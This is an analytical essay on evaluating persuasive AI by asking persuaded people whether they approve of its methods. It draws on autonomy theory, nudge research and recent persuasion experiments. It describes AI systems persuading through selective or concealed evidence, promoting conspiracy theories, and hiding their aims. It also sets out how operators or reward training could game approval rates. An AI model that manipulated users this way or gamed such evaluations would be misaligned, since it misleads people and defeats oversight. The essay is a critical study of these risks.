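# Disclosure and follow-up in approval-based evaluations of persuasive AI

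## What an approval-based evaluation asks and how it can be gamed

An approval-based evaluation tests how an AI system persuades people. Evaluators let the system persuade a group of people, then tell them how it did so and ask whether they approve of the way it changed their minds. The main result is the approval rate, the share of persuaded people who say they approve.

AI systems can be very persuasive under the right conditions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people in which a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes to a universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the question. But changing someone's mind is not in itself a harm. A doctor who talks a patient out of smoking and a swindler who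 talks a pensioner out of her savings may both have large effects, so the size of the effect does not tell them apart. We might be able to tell them apart by asking the patient and the pensioner for their own verdicts once each knows exactly what was going on.

No study appears to have run an approval-based evaluation from start to finish. The evidence on how to design one comes from related experiments on AI persuasion, the debriefing of research participants, nudges that come with a disclosure, and delayed feedback, so much of the design advice is inference.

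### The steps, with an example

In an invented case, an electricity company's AI adviser persuades 1,000 households to switch from a fixed-price tariff to an hourly-priced one, on which the price of power changes through the day. For each household, the adviser estimates the monthly bill on the new tariff and compares it with some neighbours' bills. All the figures are true, but the adviser picks only the highest neighbouring bills. A household that could expect to pay €110 therefore sees three neighbours paying €160 or more and never learns that most of the street pays about €100.

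The case is deliberately hard to judge. The adviser tells no outright lie, the tariff will suit some of these households (such as those that can run the washing machine at night), and a reasonable person could be indifferent to the method or furious about it.

The adviser here is the persuader. The company is the operator, meaning the body that runs the persuader and gains if it passes. The evaluation then goes like this:

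1. The adviser persuades the households, and the evaluators keep the transcripts.
2. Each household receives an explanation, which is an account of the method that persuaded it. Whoever writes or delivers this account is the explainer: the company, the adviser itself or some outside body.
3. The evaluators run a comprehension check, a few questions that test whether people understood the explanation. A household that cannot say which bills the adviser left out is in no position to approve of leaving them out.
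4. The evaluators wait, perhaps for an hour, perhaps for a month.
5. They put the approval question: now that you know how the adviser persuaded you, do you approve of its persuading you that way?
6. They go back to the same households in one or more follow-up waves, for instance after the first winter, and ask again. Here they are looking for regret, a later judgement that one wishes the adviser had not persuaded one, or that one had not acted on it. Some households will have stopped answering by then. This loss is called attrition, and it matters most if the households that vanish are the unhappy ones.

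Suppose 800 households say they approve of the adviser a week after reading that it "compared your bill with others in your area". Half of them might have said no if they had read that it hid every neighbour with a low bill. An approval rate therefore means very little unless whoever quotes it states which explanation people received and when they answered.

### Christman's condition and Mele's objection

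The approval question has its philosophical root in a theory of autonomy, which means governing oneself by desires that are in some real sense one's own. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, held that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, reproduces the theory's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Second, factors that inhibit self-reflection did not influence her lack of resistance. Third, her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

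People seldom attend to how a salesman influences them, so in practice much depends on a guess about what they would have done if they had. An approval-based evaluation replaces the guess with a measurement, because the evaluators describe the process to the household and see whether it objects. This is a real improvement, since Christman (1993), replying to Mele in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, conceded that hypothetical tests are notoriously problematic and that accidental factors could sway them. However, the measurement doesn't quite match Christman's condition, which, as worded, concerns resistance to a desire that is still developing, whereas the evaluators reach the household after it has switched.

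The clauses on self-reflection are harder to turn into a procedure. A waiting period may let the pressure of a sales conversation wear off, and a comprehension check identifies people who have misunderstood the method they are reflecting on. Neither would detect a household that has boasted to friends about the switch and now has a motive to approve of the adviser's method.

Christman also noticed that people can judge a desire and its origin differently. Someone may love playing the piano but hate the way a bad-tempered teacher taught it. A household can likewise be pleased with its tariff but object to the selective bills, so the approval question has to be about the method.

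One reason to leave the verdict to the persuaded person, rather than have experts list forbidden tactics, is Christman's argument that for any process that supposedly subverts autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to frighten her into filing her tax return. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls such wishes "preference-change preferences", meaning preferences about how one's preferences come to change. The approval question is meant to elicit them after the persuasion has taken place.

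Mele objected that a desire can have a good origin and still not be autonomous. Weimer (2009) retells the example in *Beyond History*. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. Her desire for heroin develops exactly as she wished. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and tries to get rid of the desire, but she can't. Although she approved of how the desire arose, she is plainly not governing herself now. Mele therefore proposed that a person autonomously possesses a desire over some period only if she is able to shed it or does not rationally judge it best to shed it.

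A single approval therefore covers too little. An electricity tariff isn't addictive, but an AI companion that persuades a lonely person to talk to it every night could put them in a position closer to Alice's, where they honestly approve in the first month and are trapped by the sixth. Follow-up surveys address part of this problem, but they would have to include a question about whether people feel able to stop, because users could keep honestly approving of the original method even after they were trapped.

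### Debriefing, the practical ancestor

Psychologists who deceive their participants have long had to explain the deception afterwards. The American Psychological Association's code requires them to do so as early as is feasible and to let participants withdraw their data. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, quotes Sommers and Miller's list of four purposes for a debriefing: to remove false beliefs (the "dehoax"), to deal with any distress, to justify the deception so that the investigators are accountable for it, and to let participants withdraw their data, which is meant to restore some of the autonomy that the study violated.

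Evaluators borrow the dehoax, the part of a research debriefing that reveals the deception, but they have to be careful with the rest. Researchers who debrief want people to leave feeling all right. Evaluators want to find out how people feel, and an explanation that also soothes and justifies ("we showed you the high bills because so many families overpay") makes people more likely to say they approve. The equivalent of the researchers' offer to withdraw is a free return to the old tariff. This could also shift the answers, since people may forgive a method more readily when they can undo its effects. The duty to debrief does not include a duty to ask for approval, although Stanley Milgram did send the participants in his obedience experiments a questionnaire about how they felt.

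Um's main objection to debriefing, that nobody can consent retroactively to a deception, applies almost unchanged to approval-based evaluations. A participant can withdraw her data, but she has still lost the chance to stay out of the study. She can later understand, forgive or tolerate the deception, but Um denies that any of these is consent. Um also argues that a researcher cannot answer an aggrieved participant by pointing out that most of the others said they would take part again, because the choice belonged to that participant. On this view, a researcher cannot answer the 100 households that object by citing a 90 percent approval rate.

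The objection is right, and it limits what an operator may claim from a good result. Approval after the fact isn't permission, but it can still be evidence about whether people can live with a method of persuasion, which is useful to know before the adviser talks to the next 100,000 households.

### What current persuasion tests score

Existing tests of AI persuasion mostly measure how far people's opinions shifted, what they did, or which arguments and tactics the system used. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) is a thorough example. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. Some then talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while a control group read slanted information cards. Everyone gave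 a final opinion and faced choices with apparent stakes, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief and behaviour against a control group. In the policy studies, they also used a language model to count eight manipulative cues in the replies, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. When they instructed the model to use such cues, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8 percent when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. Counting manipulative cues therefore does not measure their effect, and the researchers are right to want both measures.

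Neither is a verdict from the participants themselves. They did rate the model for helpfulness, objectivity and similar qualities, but only before the debriefing, which consisted of a video, a text and a compulsory comprehension quiz. The debriefing already provided the disclosure that an approval-based evaluation needs, and asking for approval after the quiz would have taken perhaps a minute per person. Akbulut and colleagues might reply that they treat manipulation as a harm to the process of reasoning, whatever its outcome, so a victim's later approval would not cancel it. That is a fair position, but it leaves experts to decide what goes on the list of cues, which Christman's argument was meant to avoid.

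A model's ranking also depends on which measure is used. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published automated measures of persuasion on the same fifteen models. Eight of the measures proved reliable, of which four score belief change, two score arguments and two score behaviour. The average rank correlation among these eight was 0.25, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine measures. The measures disagree partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks, so a low score can reflect unwillingness rather than inability. In seven of the nine measures, another language model plays the person being persuaded, so there is no human participant to debrief.

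A few recent experiments come closer. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants talked with an AI assistant that had a hidden incentive, learned what the incentive was, and rated on a seven-point scale whether it was morally wrong. They were judging the system's aim rather than its method, and they did so before the full debriefing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) let shoppers repeat a choice between a book and a cash bonus after they learned which products the system was promoting. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a rival standard, DeliberationBench, under which an AI system's influence should resemble that of a deliberative poll, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss a policy and researchers measure their views before and after.

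An approval question could also rank methods of persuasion quite differently from a measure of their effect. In a second group studied by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views for eight weeks whenever the subject came up naturally. Attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot looks almost harmless by that measure, but people may well object when they learn that an assistant they used every week had been secretly trying to change their views.

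### Persuasion can produce the approval

The main weakness of approval-based evaluation is that it relies on the judgment of people the system has just changed. If the system changed them enough, it may also have caused their approval.

Writers on nudges ran into this problem first. A nudge steers people through the way a choice is presented while leaving every option open, and Thaler and Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates cases in which people had a clear preference beforehand from cases in which the nudge produced the preference they hold afterwards. Sunstein grants, in a passage quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, that people may end up "happy and possibly grateful" for a nudge they did not want in advance. *As Judged by Themselves*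 (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) adds that for life-changing decisions the criterion can fail to give an answer, since people might be happy with their choice either way. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) argues that people can judge such a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values, and looks for an alternative test.

A full explanation does not necessarily help. Christman saw that conditioning could be so strong that a person still identifies with a desire after she learns where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general problem that a manipulated person's reflective judgements may be as tainted as the choices she is reflecting on, and that checking them against higher judgements starts a regress. Weimer reports that Christman later revised the theory so that it depends on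 whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on its history, "adequately described". Weimer doubts that this is enough. Two people could have exactly the same beliefs and values, even though one grew into them and brainwashers implanted them in the other. How each responds to the history depends on her present state of mind, and the second woman may judge it by the implanted values themselves.

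How badly this damages an evaluation depends on what the persuader changed. A household that has switched tariffs can still judge the adviser by its old views about fair dealing, but someone whom a chatbot has talked into a new political creed may have few of their old views left to judge it by. There is also some evidence that learning about a method of persuasion can turn people against it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw its tactics exposed during the conversation shifted 78 percent less towards that aim, and rated the chatbot as less ethical and less well-intentioned. In an approval-based evaluation, however, people learn of the tactics after the persuasion has succeeded, when they are presumably less resistant. At the very least, evaluators need to give the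 same explanation to people the adviser has not persuaded and ask what they think of it.

### Gaming by the operator and gaming by training

Gaming means raising the approval rate without making the persuasion more acceptable. If approval rises from 60 to 85 percent because the company changed its adviser to show typical bills from neighbouring homes, the evaluation has worked as intended. But the company might get the same rise by rewriting the explanation, which would leave the households no better off.

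An operator who controls the procedure can do this in several ways. The company can choose the explainer, and have its own service team send a friendly message where a consumer group would have been blunter. It can choose wording that is true but discloses almost nothing, such as "the adviser used local bills to put your costs in context". It can also ask in June, after two cheap months, instead of in February. None of these choices requires a false statement, and each looks defensible on its own. Dementaviciute and colleagues found weak agreement between methods and concluded that, for the most capable models, the choice of method may largely determine the ranking. This suggests that an operator's choices could also have a large effect on approval rates, but that is a plausible guess, because their comparison did not include approval measures.

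A company can game the evaluation through training without intending to. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, and if approval becomes the reward, the adviser will drift towards whatever makes households approve. It might learn to show fairer comparisons, but it might also learn to tell people during the sale that only the high bills are relevant, so that the later explanation doesn't surprise them, or to concentrate on households that approve of nearly everything. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that rewarding a system for a desired influence on people is already quite straightforward, but making it avoid unwanted influence as a side effect is much harder. Smith and colleagues note that ordinary training on people's preferences can inadvertently reward agreeable or sycophantic replies, and experiments that trained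 models on user approval have produced outright manipulation.

The remedies differ and can interfere with each other. An outside body, rather than the company, can choose the explainer, the wording and the date, and an auditor can check all three from documents. That does little about an adviser that has learned to prepare customers for the question during the sales conversation, before any explainer arrives. A fixed script and date may even make the adviser's task easier if the company trains it against them, because customers are then always asked the same question.

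## The approval question and the comparison groups

A household that says it approves may be judging the selective bills, its new opinion of hourly pricing, the money it has saved, or what the company should be free to do to everyone else. If the operator words the question, it can choose the version most likely to get a yes.

### Four things a person can approve of

After a household has read the explanation, evaluators could ask it about:

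- the method: was it acceptable for the adviser to show you only neighbours with high bills?
- the new belief: do you still think the hourly tariff is cheaper for you?
- the decision: are you content to have switched?
- the use of the method on others: should the adviser persuade other households this way?

Three invented households show how the answers can differ. A nurse who works nights charges her car at three in the morning, and her monthly bill has fallen from €125 to €95. She is glad she switched but resents being shown selective bills, because the honest figures would have convinced her too. A retired couple who are home all day now pay €140 and wish they hadn't switched, but the husband, who sold cars for forty years, thinks picking your best examples is just part of selling. A software developer is happy with both the tariff and the method, but he would not want the adviser talking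 to his mother. Evaluators who ask only about the decision would count the nurse as a success and the couple as a failure, while asking about the method would reverse both results.

Asking people whether they approve of a belief is odd. Anyone who believes that the hourly tariff is cheaper thinks the belief is true, so she will say yes almost automatically. Asking whether she still believes it after the explanation is more useful. If she drops the belief once she learns about the hidden bills, it probably depended on their being hidden. If she keeps it, she may have other reasons for it, or it may have persisted without them.

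Unlike the developer, people may be more lenient on behalf of others than for themselves. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, cite earlier research in which people tended to see nudges as fairly unproblematic, even necessary, for other people, but as unwanted interference in their own decisions. A company could therefore get a higher approval rate by asking whether the method is fine for customers in general. The evaluation should still include that question, because the company will use the result to justify talking to people who were never in the sample, but it shouldn't replace the question about the person's own case.

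Measuring how far people's beliefs moved also can't replace asking them about the method. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, only one of nine automated scores for manipulation or persuasion correlated significantly with belief change, and that correlation was weak (0.14). Participants gave their last belief rating before they learned of the assistant's hidden incentive, so we can't tell whether those who condemned the incentive also gave up the belief.

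The approval rate is based on people's answers about the method, so evaluators should probably ask about the method before the decision. Otherwise, people may answer with the size of their last bill fresh in mind. This order is a guess and hasn't been tested.

### Stated approval and costly choices

A household can say it approves without giving anything up. Evaluators could instead offer a choice with something at stake, such as a return to the old tariff, and see who takes it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* contains the experiment closest to this.

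The researchers recruited 2,012 American e-book readers, who browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive. The system randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. A second group used a chatbot that also listed them first but showed only the neutral catalogue descriptions. A third group used a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A fourth group used the same persuasive chatbot but received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to persuade without getting caught. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, and the choice of model made no significant difference.

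After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take a $1 bonus instead. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after | Keepers who switched to cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 of 133 |
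| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 of 122 |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 of 152 |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 of 155 |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 of 154 |

People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when the chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used search. The chatbot praised the sponsored books heavily, but the tactics most closely associated with success were those that made the alternatives look worse, such as adding caveats or describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. The electricity adviser's omission of the low bills is a similar tactic. Only 22.3 percent of people in the plain persuasion group reported noticing any bias, so most of them knew what had happened only when they made their second choice.

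After the debriefing, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the plain chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search. The researchers had predicted no change. They interpreted the equal keeping rates before debriefing and the small drop afterward as a sign that the models had created genuine conviction.

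The small drop of 5 points is easy to over-interpret because it is a share of everyone, including the 62 percent who had already taken the dollar and had no book left to give up. Among the people in the persuasion group who had kept their book, 26 of 152 changed their minds, or about one in six, compared with one in thirteen in the search group. Even the one-in-six figure includes both people who had chosen a sponsored book and people who had resisted the chatbot and had little to be annoyed about.

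The stakes were also very low. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of the participants preferred a single dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2. The choice therefore detects a change only when the value someone places on the book drops below $1. Someone who valued the book at $5 before the debriefing and $2 afterwards would keep it both times. Keeping the book reflects a person's view of the decision, but it is very weak evidence of their view of the chatbot's method, because a reader who is furious with the chatbot may still want to read the book.

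Most people had not lost much either. Because the system picked the sponsored books at random from titles that matched the reader's request, a promoted novel was on average about as suitable as the others. An electricity company, by contrast, would promote the tariff that earns it the most, which could cost a household hundreds of euros a year. Far more people might then reverse their decision. The session took about eleven minutes, so nobody had read the book yet, and any regret over a disappointing book would have come later.

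The procedure could have biased the answers in either direction. People had made the same choice minutes earlier and may have wanted to look consistent, but the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, which may have prompted some of them to object. The group with labels already knew that the chatbot was promoting books, and its keeping rate still fell by 5 points.

The experiment does show that some people will give up something they chose once they learn how an AI system steered them, and that a behavioural measure can detect this. An evaluation of the electricity adviser could let each household choose, for its next renewal, between the same adviser and one that shows typical bills. The household's judgement of the method, as well as of the decision, would then have consequences for it. No study appears to have tried this.

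### People who read the explanation but were never persuaded

If 80 percent of persuaded households approve of the method, that figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the method is good, because people answer such questions favourably by default. In three experiments by Wachner and colleagues, people rated their autonomy, meaning how far they felt that a choice was their own, at an average of 3.85, 3.83 and 3.88 out of 5. These averages include people who faced a nudge and people who didn't. A company that had tested only the nudged group could have advertised its 3.8 rating as proof that it respected customers, although people who hadn't been nudged gave about the same rating.

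Evaluators therefore need a comparison group that answers the same question but differs from the persuaded group in one known respect. One such group reads the explanation without having talked to the adviser. If 80 percent of persuaded households approve of the selective bills but only 45 percent of this comparison group do, the persuasion may have produced some of the approval.

It may, but the same gap could arise for a more innocent reason, as the nudge experiments show. Wachner and colleagues asked online participants whether they would take a version of a questionnaire that was five minutes longer, for no extra pay. For those who were nudged, "Longer Version" was already selected. In the first experiment, 451 people only imagined facing this question and predicted how autonomous they would feel. In the second, 454 people answered it for real. The nudge raised the share who took the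 longer version from 45 to 61 percent, and people who were nudged felt no less autonomous than those who weren't.

In the third experiment, 1,322 people either imagined the choice or really made it, and some of those who were nudged also received an explanation. Among those who only imagined the choice, expected autonomy was 3.90 without a nudge, 3.78 with one and 3.69 with a nudge and an explanation. Only the nudge with an explanation differed significantly from no nudge. Among those who really made the choice, neither the nudge nor the explanation made a difference. The researchers suggest that people are poor at predicting their own reactions and overestimate how much a nudge will bother them.

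This result needs some caution. In the third experiment the nudge did not significantly change what people chose, so many of the "nudged" participants were not influenced by it, although the autonomy result was the same among those who remembered the preselected answer. The explanation also appeared with the choice rather than after it, and people can feel autonomous without approving of the method. Still, the experiments give evaluators a reason not to treat the onlookers' answer as the correct one, because onlookers, although they haven't had their minds changed, don't know what the experience was like.

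Wachner and colleagues compared the imagined and real groups each with its own control group, rather than with each other, because the two could differ for many reasons. Evaluators could do the same. Suppose 80 percent of the persuaded households approve of the selective adviser, and 90 percent of another persuaded group approve of an adviser that shows typical bills. Among onlookers, the figures are 45 and 85 percent. Approval of the selective method is then 10 points lower among people who experienced it and 40 points lower among people who only read about it. Either persuasion or bad prediction has to account for the 30-point difference between these gaps, which excludes any general tendency of onlookers to be harsher.

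Onlookers have to read the same explanation as the persuaded group, because information about AI can change a verdict by itself. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 participants played a language model going through training, while the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then met one of three persuasive chatbots. The role-players had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded overall. But those who met a hotel-booking chatbot that promoted certain hotels as "Featured" rated it as more ethical than the video group did (5.57 against 4.88). This happened in only one of the three scenarios, so it is weak evidence that better-informed people aren't always harsher.

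### People persuaded by a plain presentation

A second comparison group ends up with the same tariff, but its adviser shows households the typical bill in the street and argues for switching without hiding anything. Each group reads an accurate explanation of its own adviser's method. If 80 percent approve in both groups, either people don't mind the selective bills or the question isn't sensitive enough to detect that they do. If approval is 80 percent for the selective adviser and 95 percent for the open one, the company can no longer present the 80 percent as a good result.

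The book experiment's result depends on the comparison group. Persuasion looks quite damaging next to search, with a drop of 5.2 points against 1.2, but those groups differed both in persuasion and in whether people used a chatbot or a search page. The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first is a closer match, and its drop was 3.2 points. Given the published margins of error, the 2-point difference between the chatbots is too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the reaction may therefore have come from learning that a chatbot had any commercial purpose, or from the debriefing itself, rather than from the persuasive tactics.

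Even this match wasn't perfect, because the persuasive chatbot wrote its own description of every book while the plain one kept the catalogue text. The groups therefore differed in how much tailored advice they got as well as in whether the advice was slanted. An operator could exploit such a difference by giving the plain group a dull leaflet, which hardly anyone would rate highly. The plain adviser should be as friendly, talkative and attentive to the household's circumstances as the real one.

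Asking only the people who were persuaded creates a further problem. The selective adviser might persuade 600 of 1,000 households and the plain one 270, roughly the proportions in the book experiment. The 270 will tend to be the households that the tariff suits best, and they may approve more for that reason alone. Random assignment makes the two full groups of 1,000 comparable, but not the 600 and the 270. Evaluators should therefore put the question about the method to everyone who talked to either adviser, including those who said no, and report the comparison between the full groups next to the approval rate. The drawback is that the answers of people who weren't persuaded dilute a strong reaction among those who were, as happened in the book experiment.

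### People persuaded in the opposite direction

In the third comparison, the adviser uses the same method to recommend the opposite choice. It tells some households to stay on the fixed price and shows them true figures, but only from the neighbours with the lowest bills, so that €110 on the hourly tariff looks expensive.

Suppose the evaluators randomly assign 500 similar households to each version. In the first group, 400 switch and are content with the decision. In the second, 400 stay and are also content. If one of the tariffs is better for each household, random assignment means that about the same share of each group would be better off switching. The adviser's recommendation could then be right for at most about 500 of the 1,000 households, so at least about 300 of the 800 contented households are mistaken. The households seem to be content with whichever choice the adviser recommended.

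If people were judging the method on its merits, we would expect them to approve of it equally whichever choice it favoured. Whether someone thinks selective examples are fair in selling or objects to them, their view shouldn't depend on which way the examples point. If households approve of the selective bills far more when the bills led to a switch than when they led to staying put, they are probably judging the outcome. Equal approval doesn't prove sound judgement, though, because an adviser that charms everyone would also produce it.

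Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran the closest thing to this comparison, with 3,996 Americans in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI system that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The rise and fall did not differ significantly in size, although automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

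People's trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after arguments for the conspiracy and by 0.37 points after arguments against it. Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against it). They rated the two as about equally unbiased, but 26.5 percent of the promoting AI's supporting claims were false, compared with 11.8 percent of the other AI's. One explanation is that participants already half believed the theories they had picked, so the promoting AI agreed with them and the other contradicted them.

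Participants' approval very much appears to result from having been persuaded, but the evidence has some gaps. The researchers measured trust before and after the conversation but collected the other ratings only afterwards, so we don't know whether those improved. No group had a neutral chat, so some of the increase in trust might have come from having any pleasant five-minute conversation with a chatbot. The paper also reports a pooled analysis of all four studies in which the AI arguing against conspiracies got the better ratings, which contradicts the paper's abstract and discussion. Most importantly, participants gave all these ratings before they learned that the AI might have lied to them, so the ratings show how much people can like a persuader they don't understand, but not whether they would approve of it once they understood it.

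The third study is closer to the electricity adviser. Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, and it still raised belief in the conspiracies by 4.55 points, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. When it argued against the conspiracies under the same instruction, it lowered belief by 11 points, largely the same effect as without the instruction. Comparing persuasion in both directions can reveal this kind of imbalance, which a fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time would miss.

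The fourth study supports asking about other people separately, because people may accept a belief well before they are willing to pass it on. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Three of the four models tested raised belief in the conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the conspiracies even when told to promote them. With each of the other three, the proportion of people willing to post in favour of the conspiracies rose by less than 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

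Everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory then went through a corrective debriefing. They read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a second AI that had the whole transcript and the first AI's instructions, and it rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first AI conversation.

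This is good news for the participants, but it makes such a debriefing awkward to use as the explanation in an approval-based evaluation. A correction that leaves people more sceptical than they were at the outset has persuaded them a second time. If evaluators then asked for approval, they would be measuring the effect of the rebuttal together with people's opinion of the original method. Giving onlookers the same debriefing would help to separate the two. Costello and colleagues did not ask about trust in AI again after the debriefing, so it is unknown whether participants kept their good opinion of the misleading AI.

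The opposite-direction comparison is also the hardest of the three to run ethically, because the adviser has to talk some households into the worse tariff. Costello and colleagues limited the harm by recruiting only undecided people and correcting the false claims before they left. An electricity company could also recruit undecided households and hold back any change of tariff until they had read the explanation. But those households would then never live with the decision the adviser talked them into, so the company couldn't learn how they would feel about it after a winter of bills.

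## How much of the persuasion method to explain

Every comparison group has to read an accurate explanation of what its adviser did, but an accurate explanation can contain almost no information. For example, "You were talking to an AI" is true of the selective adviser, the honest adviser and any other chatbot.

An explanation can disclose that an AI was involved and aimed to persuade, what it tried to get people to do and on whose behalf, the techniques and personal data it used, what it left out or got wrong, and how much it typically influences people. Most operators will readily admit to using an AI, but they have much more reason to keep quiet about what it left out and how much it typically influences people.

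### The tariff explanation at four levels

The electricity company could send households any of the four explanations below. Each repeats the text in the rows above it and adds something, and all four are true.

| Version | Text it adds | What a household can now object to |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "The adviser you talked to was an AI system." | Not having a human to talk to |
| Purpose | "Your electricity company instructed it to persuade you to take the hourly tariff, which earns the company more." | Getting a sales pitch under the name of advice |
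| Method | "It estimated your bill from your meter readings and compared it with three neighbours' bills, because a price looks better next to higher ones." | The use of meter readings and neighbours' bills, or the psychological trick |
| Full | "It had every bill in your street and showed you the three highest. Most homes there pay about €100, less than the €110 it estimated for you. About 60 in 100 households switch after talking to this adviser, and 27 in 100 when an adviser shows typical bills." | The hidden bills, and a decision that may have depended on hiding them |

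The method version is the most likely to mislead evaluators, because it looks complete and even discloses a psychological trick. But a household that approves of it has approved only of a comparison with some neighbours, which many people would accept. The nurse who resents the selective bills wouldn't object to this version, because she wouldn't know about them.

The disclosure includes switching rates because some households may learn about the hidden bills and still feel sure that they would have switched anyway. The figures suggest that more than half of those who switched would not have done so if they had seen typical bills. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) mention the "third person effect", people's tendency to think that persuasion works mainly on others, as a reason why people may not worry much about manipulation. A household can't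 learn from a typical effect whether it was one of those affected, but knowing the effect makes it harder to be confident that it wasn't. It is unclear whether this would change anyone's approval.

Researchers who study nudges have had trouble agreeing on what a disclosure should contain. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) says an earlier review found nine aspects of transparency in the messages experimenters have used, while Bruns and colleagues say the same review found eight. Michaelsen's examples are whether people can notice the nudge, what its purpose is, why anyone promotes that purpose, who is behind it, why they chose a nudge over some other measure, and which psychological mechanism it uses. Two experiments on "transparency" may therefore have tested disclosures with little in common.

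None of these six examples concerns information the nudge leaves out. That makes sense for a preselected box on a form, which usually conceals no facts about the options. But a chatbot that picks its own evidence can leave out relevant facts, so evaluators can't simply borrow a checklist from the nudge literature.

Michaelsen proposes that a disclosure meant to counter manipulation should at least reveal that a nudge is present and what it steers people towards. For the adviser, that is roughly the purpose version. It may be enough before a decision, when a forewarned household can ask the neighbours what they pay, but it isn't enough once the household has switched and the evaluators want its opinion of the method.

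### An experiment with three levels of disclosure

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how much the content of a disclosure matters. In July 2026 they had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues, chosen because an earlier study had found people persuadable on them. Participants learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Each conversation lasted two to six rounds.

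The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The control group saw no disclosure. The second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and then a banner throughout the chat. The third group saw the same badge on a longer card, with a highlighted box that began "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, described its use of facts and expert opinions, and disclosed that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim. The chatbot received no information about which group a participant was in.

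| Outcome | No disclosure | AI label | AI label, intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| "Tried to manipulate me" (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Campaign's methods are acceptable (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Campaign deserves a penalty (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

The ratings in the last three rows are estimates for someone who started out neutral on the policy.

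The AI label had no measurable effect, and statistical tests ruled out an effect on persuasion larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 97.8 percent of the group that saw it remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. In the control group, which saw no label, 98 percent said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

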